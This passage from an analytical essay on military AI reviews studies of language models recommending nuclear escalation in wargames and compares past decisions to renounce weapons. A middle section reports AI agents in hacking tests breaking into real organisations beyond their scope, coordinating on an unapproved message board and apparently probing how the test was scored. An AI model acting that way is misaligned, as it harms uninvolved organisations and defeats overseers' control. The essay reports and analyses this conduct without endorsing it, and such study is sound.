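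In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear force most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

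Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. This might reflect a bias from their training data or a reasonable judgement about a weak state's position, but the results cannot show which because the benchmark has no correct answers. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible. Many answers also changed when the same prompt was repeated, and all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts.

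The language of a prompt can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country called Alpha in the last round of what the prompt called an academic simulation. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game at once without retaliation. The models were told that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Each model played 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level with its rival, or certain to win even without a launch.

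| Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is losing | 97% | 90% |
| The two sides are level | 93% | 17% |
| Alpha will win anyway | 40% | 0% |

When Alpha was certain to win, Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese (13 per cent) than in English (53 per cent). But GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs whatever the language, so asking in Japanese would be a poor safeguard.

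Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in when Alpha was certain to win. Given an English prompt, Claude launched a nuclear attack that served no purpose in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The rate without a language instruction was 40 per cent, so adding one sentence that only asked the model to write out its analysis in English more than doubled it.

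Touchent suspects that Japanese words carry associations with the atomic bombings, though no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Claude launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English reasoning included moral vocabulary, and in 11 of 17 when it did not. Moral reasoning may have restrained the model, but Claude produced the words and the decision together, so the difference does not prove that one caused the other.

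If a sentence can make a model more aggressive, another might calm it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by repeating Rivera's simulation with a small model called Mistral-7B. The program scored every action from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average score per nation was 6.37. They then tried several changes, with ten runs of each:

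| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make its output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of about 8 per cent. With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions disappeared, but there had been only about six to begin with (0.08 per nation, over eight nations and ten runs).

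Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They show that careful users can make a model less aggressive, but they tested only one model, and tension still rose over the 14 days. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a general might find the calmer advice useless and delete the prompt that produced it.

### Goals or training

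Nobody has established why the models escalate. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suspect the training text, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect the goals that the models are given in the games. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps to design American nuclear weapons, they had models play out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The models avoided war when they set their own aims, and did so again after Red received new battlefield nuclear weapons. But when Red's instructions were to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

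League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they do not claim to have found the cause. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goal and the menu. The experiment would be cheap, and the answer matters to a defence agency. A different model might help if the training is the cause, but if the goal is the cause, the problem could come back whenever an officer tells a model to win.

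### What a simulated war can show

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Test of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, English prompts | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | At most 1.9% of answers |

Part of the gap comes from comparing whole games with single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer could therefore be serious in a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from the stories, the rules, and models provoking each other.

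The stakes in all these tests were imaginary. Touchent presented the decision as a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so a launch in the game is poor evidence of what the same model would tell a general. People also behave differently in games. League and Dawson think wargames push human players towards action, and some human teams in Schneider's crisis games launched nuclear attacks. It would therefore be unfair to compare the models in Payne's games with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A fair test would put experts and models through the same nuclear game.

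Developers have also replaced the three models Payne tested. The newer models might be more or less aggressive, so an agency would have to test the version it planned to use rather than rely on older results.

### Advice without launch authority

None of these studies shows that any state lets a language model launch nuclear weapons. In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account of his results, Payne (2026) says that nobody is "handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT". After newspapers called the models bloodthirsty, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argued that the fear of AI launching weapons distracted from more realistic threats.

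A model could influence a war without any authority to start one. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander would see the options but might never see the prompt. If the officer had told the model to win or mentioned that time was short, that wording alone might tilt the options towards force. This could happen even if the military kept a promise to leave the final decision to a human, and automation bias would make it more dangerous.

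In one of the benchmark's scenarios, Llama recommended a conventional threat in four runs out of five and an attack in the other. An officer who asked once would have had about a one in five chance of being advised to attack, with nothing to indicate that this advice was unusual. Asking many times, with different wordings, would reveal the disagreement. If the recommendation changed with the wording, the commander should probably ignore it.

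The effect of deadlines is harder to guard against. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 looked almost too restrained, and an agency that tested it only without deadlines might have approved it. A nuclear warning would impose a deadline of minutes, which would also leave officers little time to question the model's recommendation.

Language models might still be useful for studying crises in peacetime. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that strategists who refuse to use AI for analysis would have to rely on narrower evidence. Strategists could use the models to simulate thousands of crises and look for weaknesses in a plan, then check any they found by other means.

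### Agents that attacked the wrong computers

The models in these games took only actions that the designers offered or the rules allowed, but some AI agents have gone outside the limits of their task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability in which they were supposed to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests with faulty settings, according to Anadolu Agency.

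The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in a simulation. It switched off the usual safeguards on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and gave it a hacking task. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

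Human error explains some of this. If testers leave a practice network connected to the internet, an agent may reach a real company while doing what they asked. But such a mistake does not explain the Institute's result, because the model attacked targets outside its task. The increase from one model to the next also suggests that a more capable agent will not necessarily keep to its limits better, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

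### AI cyber weapons

These incidents matter most for AI cyber weapons, which would use the same skills against a real enemy. Suppose a commander orders an agent to disable an air-defence radar. The radar's network is well protected, but it uses software from a company that also supplies the regional electricity grid. The agent corrupts the company's next update, which disables the radar but also cuts power to hospitals, perhaps in neighbouring countries as well. The other side would see an attack on its civilians and might respond to that, even though the commander ordered only an attack on the radar.

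Older cyber weapons have spread beyond their targets too. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, reached computers in many other countries, but its developers had designed it to do damage only where it found a particular arrangement of machinery. Engineers could check that condition in the code, whereas an agent that finds its own route to a target has no such fixed condition.

If an agent exceeded its scope in 6.3 per cent of operations, the chance of it doing so at least once in ten independent operations would be about 48 per cent. At a rate of 29.2 per cent, the chance would be about 97 per cent. Real rates could be much lower, because these rates come from a simulation with the safeguards off. However, a military that wanted an agent to attack would have to remove at least the safeguards that make it refuse, so the agent in the Institute's test may resemble a weapon more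 closely than the public version does.

An agency could require a person to approve each new network before the agent entered it. This would prevent many mistakes but remove much of the speed that made the agent attractive. Without a barrier like this, agencies have strong reason not to release agents that could reach the systems a society depends on. A more serious threat might justify accepting more risk, but it would not make the agent more likely to stay within its orders. An agency can more easily justify using agents to defend its own networks, because it controls the boundary and can shut the agents down.

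The incidents do not show that an AI agent could start a nuclear war. OpenAI and the Institute had told their agents to hack and given them the tools to do it. A nuclear launch normally requires codes and several people acting together, and an agent that ignored its instructions would still need those people. The danger is greater in the ordinary computer networks around nuclear forces, where an agent that went beyond its task could change a file or send a message that officers later relied on. OpenAI had also believed that its agents were isolated, so a defence agency that relies on isolation to protect a nuclear network should have outside experts try to breach that isolation before any agent runs nearby.

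## Whether states that gave up weapons became less safe

Critics of abstention usually object that it leaves a country weaker than its rivals. Past decisions about atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs, biological weapons and blinding lasers provide some evidence. Governments gave up only the biological weapons and the lasers. They built both bombs despite scientists' objections, so one can only estimate how abstaining from those would have affected their security.

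### The atomic bomb after the German threat

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the American-led atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes a 1985 article in which he explained his reasoning. Rotblat had convinced himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using a bomb only by having one too and threatening to retaliate. He never imagined that they would use it, even against Germany.

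According to *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, say over dinner at the Los Alamos laboratory in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words, but he was shocked, because the Soviet Union was an ally and thousands of its people were dying every day in the war against Germany.

Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*. He resigned from the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

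Rotblat's refusal had no visible effect on the project. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of spying for the Soviets, and although he easily disproved it, they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. He later collected the reasons others gave for staying. Many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

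Abstaining at the start of the atomic bomb project would have been a serious risk. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and nobody in Britain or America could be sure how far they had got. Germany turned out not to be close to a bomb, but the Allies did not know that when they had to decide. By the end of 1944 they had better information, and could have stopped without exposing anyone to a German bomb. Stopping might have prolonged the war with Japan, though historians still dispute this, and it would not have kept the Soviet Union from working on its own bomb.

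The fear of a German bomb was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project, but once that fear had passed, people found other reasons to continue. A government that adopts nuclear AI because of a rival's programme could do the same. It could guard against this by recording at the start which intelligence would lead it to stop, and by letting staff discuss that intelligence, as Rotblat could not.

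### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials, including the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen, whose atoms then fuse and release far more energy.

In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee expected the bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs and to damage 20 to 100 times the area (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Its deuterium fuel was cheap, so designers could keep adding more until the bomb became too difficult to deliver. The committee thought a determined effort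 had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who were present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but they disagreed about whether to renounce it unconditionally. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to never building it. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide" and thought its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned it even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

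Both groups also argued that the United States would be safe without the hydrogen bomb. If the Soviets used one, the country could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs, which the majority thought would be about as effective. The advisers were willing to forgo the hydrogen bomb partly because they were relying on atomic weapons. In the same report, the committee advised the government to study ways of producing more bomb material and to step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

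Supporters of the bomb replied that the Soviet Union would build one anyway and could then intimidate the United States and its allies. President Harry Truman sided with them and announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead. The Americans exploded their first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

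The committee was too hopeful about the Soviets. The majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce the weapon within a decade, but the Soviets took six years. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would probably have failed while Stalin was alive.

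Waiting would not necessarily have put the United States in danger. The country took 33 months to go from Truman's announcement to its first full-scale test. If it had started only after the Soviet test of August 1953 and taken equally long, it would have tested a hydrogen bomb in May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union did in November 1955. If it had waited for that November test, it would have been nearly three years behind. In that period the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so a Soviet leader would still have had good reason not to attack.

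This estimate could be wrong in either direction. American physicists might have needed longer if they had done no research. The Soviets might also have been slower without an American success to show that the weapon was possible. The majority had wanted to avoid that demonstration. Either way, the estimate supports delay better than it supports the majority's promise never to build the bomb. A country with a strong deterrent could probably have waited safely to see what its rival did, as long as it kept enough expertise to catch up.

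### Biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had produced biological weapons for many years and secretly tested ways of spreading them. On 25 November President Richard Nixon renounced them all, lethal or not. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he warned of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. He said the decision would not leave Americans open to surprise, because the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries.

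Nixon gave up very little deterrence by renouncing biological weapons. The United States still had its nuclear weapons, and under the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) it also kept chemical weapons, to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed. Nixon's motives may also have been partly strategic. A book review, Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap counter to the American nuclear arsenal. Renouncing them could give the misleading impression that they had little military use.

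In 1972 governments agreed on a convention that banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly began a much larger programme, which used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, one project tried to hide a virus inside a bacterium, so that antibiotics given to kill the bacterium would release the virus.

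Evidence about Soviet motives suggests that Moscow was responding to the American biological weapons programme rather than to Nixon's decision to end it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes an older Soviet programme that had stagnated by the late 1960s, when commanders reportedly considered ending it. In 1967, two years before Nixon's decision, a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match what officials saw as an extensive and successful American programme.

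The new programme's main scientific champion was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko's false theories and suppressed the real science. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that he could get money to catch up only by promising weapons, and that he argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to create new germs. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The official records are still secret, and the scientists who later talked had not taken part in the highest-level decisions.

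On this account the Soviet leaders acted out of fear rather than to take advantage of American weakness. They believed that the American programme still existed, or at least let Ovchinnikov, a scientist who wanted funding, persuade them that it did. Keeping the American weapons would probably not have prevented the Soviet programme and might have made it easier for Ovchinnikov to argue for it. But Nixon's decision to give them up clearly failed to restrain the Soviet Union, even when a treaty reinforced it.

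He also trusted the intelligence agencies too much. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed anthrax endemic to the area, but American analysts quickly concluded that spores had escaped by accident, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet programme was until a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Kremlin papers released by the Archive show that Soviet officials decided to keep hiding it even then. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but senior Russian officials have since gone back to calling the programme defensive.

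For about 20 years, the United States faced a danger it had not fully detected. The Soviet Union never attacked it with these weapons. American nuclear weapons may have deterred an attack, or Soviet leaders may never have wanted one, and the absence of an attack is consistent with both explanations.

The known victims of the Soviet biological weapons programme were Soviet citizens. Besides the deaths in Sverdlovsk, Zilinskas describes an open-air test in the Aral Sea in which the wind carried smallpox virus to a research ship. One infected scientist passed the disease to 11 other people, and five of them died. A comparison of a country that abstains from such weapons with one that doesn't should include the second country's accidents at home.

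The United States may also have helped the Soviet programme by accident. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it declassified many documents about its old weapons in the 1970s, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design. A defence agency that gives up a dangerous kind of AI should therefore be careful about publishing its designs, even to show that it has stopped.

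### Biological defence and AI

Nixon's public statement confined American research to defensive measures such as immunisation. The National Security Council's secret memorandum added that this did not rule out research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where needed to work out what defences the country required. Officials had asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research at an earlier meeting, summarised in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

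Defensive and offensive research are hard to distinguish because much of the work is the same. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to test a vaccine against it. They may also want to make a vaccine-resistant version to find out whether an enemy could defeat the vaccine. This second experiment has a defensive purpose, but it creates something an attacker could use.

AI makes this problem worse by speeding up the early stages of such work. For example, a program might predict which changes to a virus would let it evade a vaccine. A protein made of 1,000 amino acids, each of which could change into any of 19 others, has 19,000 possible single changes and about 180 million possible pairs of changes, too many for any laboratory to test. If the program reliably picked out the few hundred most worrying ones, vaccine designers could prepare for them before they appeared in nature, but a weapons team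 could use the same list to decide what to make. The team would still need laboratories, skilled staff and a way to spread the result, but it would have fewer failed experiments.

A ban on AI throughout military biology would lead to deaths if it delayed vaccines or the detection of an outbreak. A ban only on using AI to design, produce or spread a pathogen as a weapon would keep the benefits, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids that work by any method. The exception for offensive research is difficult to judge because an agency can always say that an enemy might be making a new germ and that the agency must make it first to prepare a defence.

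An agency could make that excuse harder to use by letting outside biologists decide whether each experiment is necessary. It could also rule out creating pathogens more dangerous than those found in nature, and put vaccine work under a civilian health ministry that publishes most of its results. The most dangerous predictions would have to stay secret, but foreign governments could at least see that the programme produced vaccines. A completely secret programme would look much like the Soviet one, whose managers also called it defensive.

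### Blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers for decades to measure distances and guide weapons. A more powerful beam can permanently blind a soldier, and some armies became interested in using lasers this way. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

For years most governments ignored the idea of regulating blinding laser weapons because they thought the weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes how the ICRC, where she worked, changed their minds. From 1989 to 1991 it held four meetings of experts on how the weapons worked and how sudden blindness affects people. Opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The ICRC's experts replied with evidence of severe depression and lasting disability, and warned that small,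 portable lasers would spread quickly.

In January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding laser weapons and only the United States opposed one outright. A few months later, a Chinese company, Norinco, used a leaflet at an arms fair to advertise a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away, though its stated purpose was to jam enemy optical equipment.

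The rival's weapon helped the campaign for a ban, although such weapons often persuade governments that they need their own. Officials could no longer dismiss the danger as remote, and they could see that no country would have the weapon to itself for long. Human Rights Watch published a critical report on the American lasers in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. The Pentagon dropped its opposition on 1 September, and governments adopted the ban on 13 October.

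The Pentagon could accept the ban because it gave up little. In the same announcement it called other lasers "absolutely vital" to its forces and kept them. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or lenses. A soldier looking through binoculars therefore has less protection. Armies must take precautions against blinding people with other lasers, but accidental blindness from a legitimate laser does not break the rule. The ICRC had wanted to prohibit blinding by any means as a method of warfare, but several governments refused.

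The ban also has no inspections and does not prevent countries from developing or stockpiling the weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. It entered into force in 1998. China joined that year and the United States in 2009. *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a page in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, lists 130 parties.

The ICRC called the ban on blinding lasers the first since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). Inter Press Service cited unconfirmed reports of earlier use in the Iran–Iraq war and the former Yugoslavia. No army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers with lasers on a large scale since the ban, which may be because of the ban or because bullets and shells were effective enough. Either way, there is no sign that the countries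 that joined became less safe.

### When giving up a weapon was safe

| | Military value | Another deterrent | Concealment | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 | Very high | None against an atomic attack | Easy in wartime | Little outside the project |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Uncertain for a country with many atomic bombs | Atomic bombs | Research easy to hide, tests hard | Strong among the advisers |
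| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Easy | Strong |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Modest | Ordinary weapons | Stockpiles easy to hide, wide use hard | Grew quickly during the campaign |

Governments gave up the two weapons they needed least. Stigma made this easier, but the Pentagon changed its position on lasers only when it could keep the useful ones, and moral horror at the hydrogen bomb did not stop Truman from developing it. Biological weapons were easy to hide, which did not stop Nixon from renouncing them, though it allowed the Soviet Union to cheat. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and the two successes may show only that giving up a weapon of little value is safe.

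Ukraine is the best-known example on the other side. It agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises about its security, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Moscow had controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine may never have had a usable deterrent. But many Ukrainians regret the decision, and Ukraine's experience is a fair warning to any country that would have nothing left to deter an attack. An established nuclear power that refused to use AI in some function, however, would still have its missiles and submarines.

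Automated nuclear launch most resembles the two weapons that governments abandoned, because it adds little for a country with submarines at sea and most nuclear states have promised some form of human control. It is also as easy to hide as a germ laboratory, so a country that gives it up should expect that a rival might cheat. Software for finding submarines is closer to the hydrogen bomb. Its military value could be very high and hardly anyone finds it abhorrent, so governments will probably build it whatever their scientists advise. It may also be harder to monitor than the hydrogen bomb was, because testing software leaves no fallout for another country to detect.

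The comparison with all four weapons fails because AI, unlike them, is a general technology. A country that renounces automated launch will still use AI in medicine, business and the rest of its armed forces. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable noted that governments developed and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI research. It put spending on the atomic bomb project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion.

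A country risks less by abstaining from one use of AI, because it keeps its engineers and computers. The United States would have risked falling years behind if it had stopped all work on the hydrogen bomb, but a country that refuses automated launch could probably build the system within months if the threat changed. Rivals know this too, and may not believe that the country has given anything up.

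A refusal by a scientist or company also achieves less when an agency can easily replace them. One physicist's departure did not slow the atomic bomb project, and the Pentagon quickly found another supplier when Anthropic refused its terms. A refusal might achieve more in work that few people can do, such as checking whether nuclear warning software is safe.

The ban on blinding lasers is probably the best model for a limited renunciation, since governments gave up one use of a technology and kept the rest. Its wording would need to change for AI. A laser built to blind people differs physically from a rangefinder, at least in its power, but an officer could use an ordinary language model to choose nuclear targets even though nobody designed it for that. A ban on AI "specifically designed" to launch nuclear weapons would miss such a case, so a rule for AI would have to forbid the use itself.
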